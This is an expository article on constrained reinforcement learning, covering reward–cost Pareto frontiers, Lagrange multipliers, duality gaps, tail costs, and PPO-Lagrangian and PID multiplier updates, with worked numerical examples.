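# Reward–cost Pareto frontiers in constrained and Lagrangian reinforcement learning

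## Maximising reward under a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to do a task well while keeping some kind of harm below a set level. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that scores what happened, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The constrained version adds a second number, the cost, which counts unwanted events such as collisions. The designer limits how much cost the agent may accumulate.

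*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of test environments from OpenAI. In one example that illustrates these terms, a simulated robot drives across a flat floor towards a goal, which moves each time the robot reaches it. The floor also has randomly placed circular hazard zones that the robot can drive through. The robot earns reward for getting closer to the goal and more for reaching it, and it incurs one unit of cost for every time step it spends inside a hazard. The episode ends after 1,000 steps, and the next one begins with a new random layout.

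The robot's policy is the rule that turns its sensor readings into actions, here a neural network that outputs probabilities over possible movements. The policy's return is the total reward in an episode, averaged over many episodes. The episode cost is the total cost averaged in the same way, which for this robot is the average number of steps per episode spent in a hazard zone. Return and cost conflict because the quickest route to a goal often crosses a hazard. When Ray and colleagues trained agents on reward alone, the agents had high returns and high costs.

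### The constrained problem and its Lagrangian

The usual formal statement is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which most papers in the field credit to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its return, J_C(π) is its average episode cost, and d is the cost limit. Ray and colleagues set d = 25 in their experiments, so their robot may spend 25 of its 1,000 steps in hazards, or 2.5% of its time. A policy at or below the limit is feasible. Among feasible policies only return matters, and the formula gives no credit for bringing the cost down from 20 to 10. (Some papers discount both totals, so that later steps count for less. Results usually come as plain sums.)

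Standard training algorithms maximise a single number and have no slot for a side condition. The common remedy is to fold the condition into the objective, which gives the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The Lagrangian scores a policy as return − λ(cost − limit), where the multiplier λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost. For example, suppose the limit is 25 and there are two invented policies, a fast one with return 25 and cost 50, and a careful one with return 20 and cost 20. At λ = 0.1, the fast policy scores higher, with 25 − 0.1 × 25 = 22.5 against 20 + 0.1 × 5 = 20.5. At λ = 0.2, the careful policy scores higher, with 21 against 20. The two policies tie at λ = 1/6.

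The method maximises L over policies and minimises it over λ, and the minimisation enforces the cost limit. If a policy is above the limit, the bracket is positive, so increasing λ lowers L without bound and the policy cannot be optimal. If a policy is below the limit, the minimising λ is zero and L equals the return. In practice, training alternates between improving the policy with λ fixed and adjusting λ.

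Two algorithms for improving the policy recur throughout this literature. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, limits how far each update can move the action probabilities. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, also discourages large changes but needs less computation. It removes any gain in the objective from moving a probability too far in one update. Neither algorithm accounts for costs in its original form. TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian do so by using the Lagrangian as the objective and adjusting λ automatically.

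### The frontier and its slope

The best policy depends on the cost limit d. The task's Pareto frontier is the highest return that any policy can reach at each level of cost. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) describes each point on the frontier as a policy that no other policy beats on both return and cost. Solving the constrained problem means finding the point on the frontier that corresponds to d.

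The true reward–cost frontier is a property of the task, and nobody can compute it for a robot with a neural-network policy. Experimenters approximate it by training many agents and plotting each one's reward and cost. This measured frontier also depends on the training method, and it may lie below the true one.

The slope of the frontier, which Spoor and colleagues write as dR/dC, is the return lost per unit of cost removed. Between the two invented policies above, return falls by 5 while cost falls by 30, so the slope is 1/6, which is also the penalty per unit of cost at which they tied. Where the frontier is steep, tightening the limit slightly loses a lot of return, and Spoor and colleagues call the limit restrictive there. The policy can be made safer with almost no loss of return where the frontier is flat.

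Setting a cost limit requires knowing how much return is lost by tightening it, which is given by the slope of the reward–cost frontier. It also requires knowing whether training will produce a policy whose cost is close to the limit. With neural networks, the Lagrangian method does not guarantee that the final policy is feasible. Training may stop with the cost above the limit, which is unsafe, or well below it, which may waste return. Finishing ten units under the limit loses little return where the frontier is flat, but can lose so much where it is steep that the policy is no longer useful.

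### Why set a limit and not a penalty

A simpler way to discourage hazards is to subtract a fixed penalty per unit of cost from the reward and run ordinary reinforcement learning. This is the Lagrangian with λ held constant, and Ray and colleagues give several arguments against it.

They argue mainly that a designer usually knows what level of safety she wants but has no formula for calculating, before training, the penalty that will produce it. If the penalty is too low, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay enough, reckless driving is profitable despite the fine. Under a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the fine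 until the car meets it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same case for deep learning in general. In one example, they wanted to remove at least half of a neural network's parameters. Finding the right penalty by bisection took seven full training runs, whereas a constrained method can do it in one. In another, a classifier's average predicted probability for one class had to reach 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. When they used an automatically adjusted multiplier instead, 15 of the same 20 values worked as its step size. They concede that a finer grid might well turn up a penalty that works, which seems right, and the comparison is about how precisely each setting must be tuned. Both examples use classifiers. A robot's cost is harder to measure because the training program has to estimate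 it from a limited number of noisy episodes, so the result may not carry over as neatly.

For some problems, no fixed penalty works. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some limit between 0 and 1. Whatever the penalty weight, the penalised objective is smallest at one end of the interval. The end at π/2 breaks the limit, while the end at 0 keeps sin x lower than required and makes cos x larger than necessary. Whether constrained reinforcement learning has this problem depends on the shape of its reward–cost frontier.

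Ray and colleagues add that a fixed penalty ignores the requirement to be safe during training, even if the final policy is safe. This is a weaker argument for the Lagrangian methods they went on to test because, as they say, standard algorithms of this type have to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

Their last argument is that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, beyond which reducing the measured cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. A limit expresses this directly. A fixed penalty still applies to every unit of cost, so the agent will give up return to lower a cost that is already acceptable.

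That holds if the designer knows where the saturation point is. She probably does for a legal emissions cap or a torque rating. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is often better for soft preferences and for proxy quantities with no clear threshold. The benchmark limits are harder to justify, since no engineering standard permits 25 steps in a hazard zone but forbids 26. Spoor and colleagues complain that people often set the limit arbitrarily, without asking how restrictive it is. Still, even an arbitrary limit has an advantage over an arbitrary penalty, because anyone can check whether the trained agent met it. Relaxing the limit is also easy to notice, whereas lowering a penalty weight can pass for routine tuning.

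### If the cost function is wrong

A more basic objection is that, even if all of this is true, someone still has to specify the cost function correctly. Much of the worry about advanced AI systems is about misspecification, where a designer writes a reward function that looks right and the agent finds a way to score well on it while doing something the designer never wanted. A cost function can be misspecified too. If it leaves out a hazard, the agent can stay within its cost limit and still be dangerous. On this view, constraints just move the alignment problem from one function to another.

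Ray and colleagues devote a section to the objection, and reply that constraints are compatible with the methods people already use against misspecification. If a program can learn a reward function from human judgements, it can learn a cost function the same way. They also conjecture that splitting behaviour into "do"s and "don't"s makes the learning easier and helps it carry over to new tasks. For example, a rule against hitting people still applies when a robot switches from assembling widgets to assembling doodads, even though the reward function for widgets is of little use for doodads.

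They offered this as a conjecture, and later work supports parts of it. In *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning* (2024), a robot arm learns from demonstrations to avoid four cups. It still avoids them when the start and goal positions are shifted, which is a modest change of task. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, changed the robot instead of the task. They learned a cost function from feedback on a simple wheel-less robot called Point, then used it to train a four-legged one, Doggo, from scratch. On the goal task, with a cost limit of 40, Doggo reached a return of 1.20 at a cost of 37.3. With the true cost function, it reached 1.45 at a cost of 40.9. The gap is small, but both returns are very low (Point gets about 26 on its version of the task), and the averages cover only three training runs. The feedback also came from a script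 with access to the true costs, so the experiment leaves out human error, which is a large part of the objection.

Learned constraints can also fail to transfer. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that a constraint inferred from safe demonstrations covers all the states from which the demonstrator could no longer avoid failure. If an expert drives through a forest without hitting a tree, the inferred constraint covers the trees and also every state from which this driver in this car could no longer avoid a crash. That region is smaller for a car with better brakes, so the constraint does not simply carry over. Chirra and colleagues avoided some of this problem by learning from labels on unsafe behaviour and by hiding the robot's own motion data from the cost function.

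A cost function need not be written by hand, and a good one can sometimes be reused, but neither fact guarantees that it is complete. Chirra and colleagues say that for driving, a cost function covering aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and everything else is inherently hard to design. Any frontier of return against cost has the same problem, because its horizontal axis measures only the events that somebody chose to count.

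### What the limit leaves open in a single episode

Even with a perfect cost function, the standard limit constrains only J_C, which is an average over episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that such a constraint does not guarantee that each individual run stays within the limit, and that experimenters can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) describes a policy with zero cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, yet one episode in ten costs four times the limit. A policy could even have a cost of 100 in one episode out of four and still meet the limit, provided the other three cost nothing. The Lagrangian does not prevent this, because λ depends only on the average cost, and two policies with the same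 average get the same penalty however their costs are spread across episodes.

Tetteh and Fleming ran policies from five standard algorithms for 100 episodes each on three navigation tasks. The ten highest-cost episodes for each policy averaged 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of the policies also exceeded the limit on average, so they are weak evidence that an average within the limit can hide high-cost episodes. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which computes a new penalty at every update, provides a clearer example. On the first goal task, its average cost was 19, within the limit of 25, but its ten highest-cost episodes averaged 139. Its return was only 2.9, compared with about 25 for the three best-scoring algorithms.

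Stricter formulations exist. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists one that requires the total cost of an episode to stay within the threshold with probability 1:

P(Σ c_t ≤ d) = 1

where c_t is the cost at step t (the survey's version discounts later steps). In between lie limits on the average of the worst 10% of episodes, or on the probability of exceeding some total. Any of these shrinks the set of feasible policies, so the best attainable return can only stay the same or fall. How far it falls seems to depend on the task. In navigation among dense hazards, Tetteh and Fleming found that return collapsed before the worst episodes came within the limit. On two simulated running tasks, simply training the Lagrangian methods to a lower average limit was enough to bring the worst episodes under control without collapsing return.

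## The shape the frontier should have in theory

The standard limit applies to the average cost over episodes, so an agent can meet it by choosing at random, for each episode, between a cautious policy and a fast one. Because the agent can mix policies this way, the true frontier must be concave, which means that a straight line between any two of its points never passes above it. Each extra unit of permitted cost therefore adds at most as much return as the unit before.

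### An example with three routes

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by three routes and takes one of them in each episode. The numbers are invented.

| Route | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A, around every hazard | 10 | 0 |
| B, past the edge of one hazard | 18 | 10 |
| C, straight through | 22 | 40 |

With a limit of 25, a robot that must always take the same route should take B, which earns 18 and leaves 15 units of permitted cost unused. It does better if it tosses a fair coin before each episode, taking B on heads and C on tails. Its average cost is then (10 + 40)/2 = 25 and its average return is (18 + 22)/2 = 20. By biasing the coin, the robot can reach any other point on the straight line between B and C, and it can reach the line between A and B in the same way. Mixing A with C is worse than taking B, because at an average cost of 10 the mixture returns 13 and B returns 18.

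The frontier therefore has two sloping pieces. Its slope is 8/10 = 0.8 below a cost of 10, and 4/30, or about 0.13, between 10 and 40. Above 40 it is flat, because the robot already achieves its maximum return at a cost of 40. Tightening the limit from 40 to 10 reduces the return by 4, and tightening it from 10 to 0 reduces it by another 8.

### Why the true frontier is always concave

A real task has far too many policies to list, but the coin works there too. Write F(d) for the best return at limit d. F never falls as d grows, since every policy that met the old limit also meets a looser one. For concavity, take two limits d₁ and d₂ and the best policy for each. Before every episode, pick the first policy with probability m and the second otherwise. The average cost is at most m·d₁ + (1 − m)·d₂, and the average return is the same mixture of the two best returns. The best policy at the in-between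 limit must do at least as well:

F(m·d₁ + (1 − m)·d₂) ≥ m·F(d₁) + (1 − m)·F(d₂)

This is the definition of a concave function.

The robot has to remember the result of the coin flip for the whole episode, whereas policies in this field usually react only to the current state. However, some memoryless policy always does equally well on average. The standard way to show this is to describe a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there.

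Let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h of the episode. These probabilities together form the policy's occupancy measure. Expected return is the sum, over all steps, states and actions, of q_h(s, a) times the reward, and expected episode cost is the same sum with costs in place of rewards. Both are linear in q but not in the policy's action probabilities, because changing those probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent reaches later states.

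Not every set of numbers is a possible q. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) sets out the conditions for episodes of fixed length. The numbers cannot be negative, the first step must match the distribution of starting states, and after that the agent can act in a state only as often as it arrives there:

Σ_a q_h(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} p(s | s′, a′) · q_{h−1}(s′, a′)

Here p(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in s′. These conditions are linear, so the average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. Choosing the best q subject to them and to the cost limit is a linear programme, which standard software can solve exactly if the states and actions are few enough to list. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Altman, 1999) bases its treatment of the finite case on this reduction. The limit d appears only as the right-hand side of one inequality,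 and the best value of a linear programme is always a concave function of such a number. With finitely many states and actions, this function is made of straight pieces, as in the route example.

Going from q back to a policy takes one division:

π_h(a | s) = q_h(s, a) / Σ_b q_h(s, b)

Suppose the coin-tossing robot reaches a junction at a given step in 60 episodes out of 100 and turns left in 45 of those 60. The memoryless policy turns left there with probability 45/60 = 0.75. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) proves that, for discounted problems, a policy built this way has the same occupancy measure as the original, and so the same average return and cost.

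Tossing the coin again at every step is different from tossing it once. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other passes it on the right, a robot that keeps switching between them may keep changing direction in front of it. In a footnote to *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, Beutler and Ross (1985) warn that mixing two equally good policies step by step can do worse than either.

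Reaching the optimum takes little randomness. For long-run averages under a single limit, Beutler and Ross report that some optimal policy randomises between two actions in at most one state and is deterministic everywhere else. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* gives a similar result for discounted totals, where an optimal policy under M limits needs at most M more actions than a deterministic one. The robot with three routes needs one random choice, at the fork between B and C.

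### The multiplier as the price of cost

Because the frontier is concave, the Lagrange multiplier λ measures its slope. For a fixed λ, policies with the same value of return − λ × cost lie on a straight line of slope λ in the plot of return against cost. Maximising that value means sliding the line upwards until it just touches the frontier. Where the frontier is smooth, the two have the same slope at that point. The λ that leads to a policy with cost d is therefore the slope of the frontier at d, which is the rate at which the best achievable return rises with permitted cost.

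The height of this touching line at cost d is the largest value of the Lagrangian for that λ. The line lies on or above the whole frontier, so its height can never be less than F(d). Minimising over λ tilts the line until it touches the frontier at d itself. In the route example with d = 25:

- At λ = 0.5, route B has the highest Lagrangian, with 18 + 0.5 × 15 = 25.5.
- At λ = 0.05, route C has the highest, with 22 − 0.05 × 15 = 21.25.
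- At λ = 4/30, B and C both reach exactly 20, which is the lowest maximum for any λ and also the best achievable return.

A designer can use the optimal λ to estimate how much return changes per unit change in the cost limit, but only for small changes. At d = 25, where λ is 0.13, the estimated loss from tightening the limit to zero is about 25 × 0.13 = 3.3 units of return. The true loss is 10, because the frontier steepens as the limit falls. Because the frontier is concave, any such error understates the loss from a large tightening or overstates the gain from a large loosening. At a corner such as B, where the slope changes abruptly, the optimal λ is not unique, and any value from 0.13 to 0.8 is optimal for a limit of 10.

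The effective weight on cost also depends on how the software scales the gradients. Spoor and colleagues rescale the cost gradient (the direction in which changing the policy's parameters would increase its cost fastest) to the same size as the reward gradient. This makes λ comparable across tasks, but the effective weight is then λ times the ratio of the reward gradient's size to the cost gradient's original size. That ratio changes during training, so λ alone no longer gives the frontier's slope.

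### What no fixed multiplier can single out

Beutler and Ross prove that neither return nor cost ever rises as λ grows. But the cost can jump past the limit, so a designer cannot always hit the limit exactly by raising λ. In the route example, every λ above 0.8 selects A, every λ between 0.13 and 0.8 selects B, and every smaller λ selects C. The cost jumps from 40 to 10, and no λ on either side of the jump gives a cost of 25.

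At the jump, where λ = 4/30, routes B and C tie, and so does every mixture of them. The equal mixture is the right answer for a limit of 25, but an algorithm that maximises the penalised reward may just as well return C, whose cost is 15 over the limit. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy wins equally often, even "always rock", which the opponent could exploit after noticing it, so knowing the opponent's best strategy is not enough to find one's own. If training keeps adjusting λ around the tie, the policy tends to switch between B and C, which is one source of the oscillation often seen in Lagrangian methods.

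A fourth route, D, has a return of 12 and a cost of 5. No other route beats it on both counts. Yet D scores higher than A only if λ is below 0.4, and higher than B only if λ is above 1.2, so D is not the best route at any λ. Missing D does no harm when only averages matter, because choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives an average return of 14 at the same average cost. Likewise, in the problem of minimising cos x while limiting sin x, which Ramirez and colleagues used to show that penalties can fail, every point between the two ends of the interval is worse than some random mixture of the ends.

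D does matter to someone who cannot randomise, because it is the best single route at a limit of 5. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that randomisation is hard to justify in applications such as autonomous driving, where people will want to know why the system acted as it did. But the best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best randomised one, and finding out whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast on all large cases. The proof shows that the problem is as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. The frontier for deterministic policies can also have dents, as it does at D.

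Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which even the right multipliers do not help. An agent moves between a base and two monitored places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each monitored place, and should spend as much of the rest as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the monitored places, and from there it can stay or return. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability at every step solves the problem, with a third of the time spent in each place.

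A designer could try to get this result with fixed rewards by giving one unit for each step at the base and a set weight for each step at each monitored place. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to base whenever it can and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for at least one of the monitored places. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays at that place for good. If both weights equal 1, all policies earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer one over another. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a class of problems that includes CMDPs cannot be expressed with a reward function that stays fixed over time.

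As a remedy, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose letting λ keep changing after training. They make λ an input to the policy, alongside the state, and train the policy to do well for a range of λ values. When the agent is in use, a simple rule raises each multiplier while its requirement is behind target and lowers it while the requirement is ahead. The multipliers therefore record past shortfalls and make the agent switch between policies. The researchers prove that, over a long enough run, the agent meets every requirement with probability 1 and earns close to the best possible reward, with an error proportional to the rule's step size. In their simulation of the three places, the agent did not spend exactly a third of any ten-step stretch at the monitored place they tracked, but it averaged a third over all stretches.

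They also tested a larger version in which an agent moving around a square had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But this version had no separate reward to maximise, so the results don't measure how much return the method gives up to satisfy the constraints.

The guarantee applies to the whole training run, while the multiplier λ is still changing. A developer who freezes the policy at the end of training gets one that depends on the last value of λ, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that this policy need not be close to optimal. The developer could instead save the policies from training and draw one at random each time, but they call storing the full sequence impractical for neural networks. With a single cost limit, though, two well-chosen policies would be enough in theory, one on each side of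 the limit.

### Zero duality gap, and what remains of it for neural networks

The lowest maximum of the Lagrangian is never less than the best return under the limit, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. For a robot that must commit to one of routes A, B and C, the best return at d = 25 is 18 and the lowest maximum is 20, so the gap is 2. Letting the robot choose its route with the coin raises the best return to 20 and closes the gap.

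In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove that this happens in general if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). The policy may use any probability distribution over actions. As in the argument above, occupancy measures form a convex set, so the best return is concave in the limit, and concavity together with Slater's condition closes the gap. They conclude that varying the limits and varying the penalty weights trace the same Pareto front. That is true of the front as a whole, but the three routes show why it can mislead. Each point on the line between B and C maximises the Lagrangian for some λ, but no λ picks it out from the others on that line. The same four researchers' 2021 paper on state augmentation makes this distinction between finding the optimal value and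 finding an optimal policy.

A limit of zero collisions always violates Slater's condition, because the count cannot go below zero. Beutler and Ross note that when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost, some problems cannot be solved with any finite multiplier. This would happen, for example, if return grew like the square root of cost near zero, because the slope there would be infinite. The Lagrangian method may still work at such a limit (in the route example, any λ above 0.8 gives zero cost), but the theorem does not guarantee it.

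The result also assumes that the environment follows one fixed set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where the designer knows a transition probability only to within a range and judges each policy by its worst case. The gap is positive in this example but disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. This is plausibly because the formula for replacing a coin with a memoryless policy uses visit frequencies, which depend on the transition probabilities, so a policy that matches the coin under one set of probabilities may not match it under another.

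For neural networks, Paternain and colleagues prove a weaker version. Suppose that for any policy, some setting of the network's parameters reproduces its action probabilities in every state with a total error of at most ε. The optimal dual value then falls short of the true optimum by at most

(B_r + λ·B_c) · ε/(1 − γ)

where B_r and B_c are the largest possible reward and cost in one step, γ is the discount factor, and λ is the optimal multiplier for a slightly tighter limit. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the fraction equals 1, so the loss is at most one step's largest reward plus λ times one step's largest cost. This is small next to a total that can reach 100 times B_r. Since λ is the slope, the bound is weakest where the frontier is steep.

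Ordinary networks probably do not have a small ε. Paternain and colleagues concede that most policies in the literature do not meet the condition, because the network outputs only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. Suppose a vehicle must steer around an obstacle straight ahead. A network that outputs a mean steering angle and a spread cannot put half its probability on hard left and half on hard right, and the closest bell curve may peak at straight ahead.

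A second assumption is that training can maximise the Lagrangian for each λ, or come within some error δ of the maximum. Paternain and colleagues tested this in a grid world where an agent had to reach a goal by one of two bridges and avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they maximised the Lagrangian with an exact shortest-path algorithm, the duality gap effectively vanished. When they used a single step of policy-gradient training instead, the gap shrank more slowly and only to near zero. When they forced the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares as one, the gap grew, and with the coarsest grouping the agent could not learn a successful policy. Nobody can run the exact version for a robot with a large neural network, so δ is unknown there. The theorem makes the Lagrangian approach sound in principle, but it does not quantify how far a trained policy lies below the true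 frontier.

### Checking a measured frontier

Despite these difficulties, the theory still holds for choosing at random between two trained policies, which requires only saved copies of both, whatever their architecture and however badly training went. This provides a way to check experiments without knowing the true frontier.

Suppose an experimenter trains three policies and measures returns of 18, 18.5 and 22 at costs of 10, 25 and 40. Choosing between the first and last policies with a fair coin gives an average return of 20 at an average cost of 25, so the middle policy lies at least 1.5 below the true frontier. In general, wherever a measured frontier dips below the straight line between two of its points, it lies below the true frontier by at least the size of the dip. A concave curve does not show that the measured frontier is the true one, since a method that is equally poor at every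 cost can also produce a concave curve.

A dent is more informative when the curve comes from a multiplier sweep. An exact maximiser never selects a point like D, so all the policies in the sweep would lie on a concave curve. A dent then means that training fell short of the maximum for some values of λ, or that the measurements are noisy. The curve that Spoor and colleagues measured for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is steep, then flat, then steep again, so it fails the concavity check. Noise could well explain a dent smaller than the spread between training runs. Smoothing can also create or hide a dent. Joining neighbouring points with straight lines is safer, because randomising between the two policies can achieve any point on the line between them.

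These results concern averages. The robot that tosses a coin between B and C meets its limit of 25, but half of its episodes have a cost of 40. Replacing the coin with a memoryless policy preserves the averages but guarantees nothing about the spread. Mixing is easy to defend for harms that add up across episodes, such as wear or emissions, because low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, but it is much harder to defend if a cost of 40 in one episode means that somebody gets hurt.

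A designer who wants every episode to stay within 25 has to give up the coin and take route B, which lowers the return from 20 to 18. If every episode must stay within 5, the best choice is D, the route that no multiplier selects. Methods for this stricter requirement usually change what the agent can observe. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes a method by Sootla and colleagues that adds a running tally of the constraint to the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the tally shows a violation. An agent trained this way can drive faster while it has cost to spare and slow down as it approaches the limit, which a policy that observes only its surroundings cannot do.

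## How the multiplier is trained

A designer who sets a cost limit does not know the corresponding λ, so training has to find λ while the policy is still learning. PPO-Lagrangian does this by adjusting λ after each batch of episodes. Most other methods for training λ modify this rule.

### One iteration of PPO-Lagrangian

Each iteration begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of steps. In an example from *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, that number is 20,000, or 20 episodes of a 1,000-step task. A full run of 10 million steps has 500 iterations. The program averages the episodes' total costs to estimate J_C.

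It then estimates two advantages for every action in the batch. The reward advantage A_R is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy usually collects from that state, and the cost advantage A_C is the same quantity for cost. Two neural networks called critics provide the usual amounts by learning to predict future reward and future cost. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) keeps the two critics separate because λ may change quickly. Some earlier methods trained a single critic on the penalised reward, and its predictions go out of date whenever λ changes.

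The policy update uses a weighted difference of the two advantages:

A = (A_R − λ·A_C) / (1 + λ)

PPO makes an action more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative, within its usual limits on policy change. Suppose that cutting across a hazard has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3. At λ = 0.5, A is 0.5/1.5 = 0.33, so the robot will cut across more often. At λ = 1, A is −0.5, so it will do so less often. Dividing by 1 + λ stops the policy updates from growing as λ grows, without changing the sign of A.

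The program corrects λ in proportion to the excess cost:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d))

Here η is the learning rate of λ. With η = 0.035, an average cost of 60 and a limit of 25, λ rises by 0.035 × 35 = 1.225. If the next batch has an average cost of 15, λ falls by 0.35.

Another library, SafePO, passes the excess cost to the Adam optimiser instead of taking this raw step. Its documentation page, *Lagrangian Methods*, gives the same learning rate and limit, and a starting λ of 0.001. Adam divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, so under a constant excess of any size, λ rises by about 0.035 per iteration and would take 35 iterations to rise by 1.225. Adam also averages recent gradients, so λ can keep rising after the cost falls below the limit. With Adam's usual settings, if the cost had been 60 for a long time and then dropped to 15 for good, λ would keep rising for about 14 more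 iterations.

OmniSafe's documentation gives the raw formula, but its code passes the excess cost to whichever optimiser the user configures, then clips λ at zero. The step of 1.225 is therefore right only for plain gradient descent, and two experimenters who both report PPO-Lagrangian with η = 0.035 may have trained λ at very different speeds. The documentation also puts the λ update after the policy update, whereas the PPO-Lagrangian code updates λ first, so the policy update uses the new penalty.

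### Why the theory wants a slow multiplier

In theory, the λ update should use the cost of the best policy for the current λ. The algorithm only has the cost of the current policy, which is still adapting to earlier values of λ. If λ changes slowly, the policy has time to adapt and the difference between the two costs is small.

*An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) traces this idea to a 2005 paper by Vivek Borkar. He showed that λ converges to its optimal value if the policy and critic learn on a faster timescale than λ. The standard way to do this is to shrink all the learning rates during training, with λ's shrinking fastest, so that its ratio to the others tends to zero. In 2018, Chen Tessler and colleagues applied the gradient update of λ to deep reinforcement learning in their algorithm Reward Constrained Policy Optimization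 (RCPO).

Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that RCPO's guarantee covers only convergence to a locally optimal policy or a stationary point, and that Borkar's is asymptotic, so it gives no error bound for a finite run. The constant η in the formula above does not meet the two-timescale condition anyway. Meeting it would also make training less safe, because a slow multiplier allows many policies to break the limit before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues observe.

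### Why λ oscillates

Unless λ hits zero, it equals its starting value plus η times the sum of all past excess costs. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 0.01, the limit is 25, and successive batches have average costs of 65, 55, 45, 35 and 25. After each batch, λ is 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0 respectively. It reaches its highest value just as the cost comes down to the limit. The large penalty pushes the cost further down, and λ starts to fall only once the cost is below the limit. By the time the cost climbs back to the limit, λ is at its lowest, so the cost rises above the limit again.

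Control engineers use the term "integral control" for a correction based on accumulated error. In one run by Stooke and colleagues, a four-legged robot pressed buttons under a cost limit of 200. Both the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ lagging the cost by a quarter of a cycle. Stooke and colleagues identify this lag as typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

A 1988 analysis by Platt and Barr, which Stooke and colleagues build on, explains when the oscillation dies out. Let x be the policy's parameters, f(x) the negative of its return, and g(x) its cost minus the limit. If training changes x and λ continuously, and α is the learning rate of λ, then

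ẍ + A·ẋ + α·g(x)·∇g(x) = 0, where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

One dot means a rate of change and two dots mean an acceleration. This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The last term pulls the cost back to the limit, and a larger α makes the spring stiffer. The matrix A acts as friction and depends on how sharply return and cost curve as the parameters change. If A is positive definite, there is friction in every direction, and training settles at a solution that meets the limit.

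The robot with three routes shows what happens without friction. Suppose it takes route C in a share m of its episodes and route B in the rest, so that its return is 18 + 4m and its cost is 10 + 30m. Both are straight lines in m, so A is zero. With a limit of 25 the equation becomes

m̈ = −900α(m − ½)

The share oscillates around the correct value of one half forever. This case is idealised because a neural network does not adjust m directly, but it suggests that oscillation will be worst where the frontier is nearly straight.

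### Proportional and derivative control

Stooke and colleagues keep the accumulated error and add two terms that respond faster. After each batch, their PID update (for proportional, integral and derivative) computes

Δ = J_C − d
I ← max(0, I + Δ)
∂ = max(0, J_C − J_C,previous)
λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·∂)

The proportional term K_P·Δ depends only on the present excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost falls. The integral term K_I·I is the old gradient update, with K_I in place of η. The derivative term K_D·∂ raises λ while the cost is rising, even below the limit. Because ∂ cannot be negative, this term never slows a fall in cost.

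FSRL, a library that implements this rule, has default gains of K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.0005 and K_D = 0.1. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost has just risen from 50 to 60, and the accumulated excess is now 400. Then λ = 1.75 + 0.20 + 1.00 = 2.95. If the cost drops to 30 in the next batch, λ = 0.25 + 0.20 + 0 = 0.45. The penalty falls even though the cost is still 5 over the limit, whereas with the integral term alone it would still be rising.

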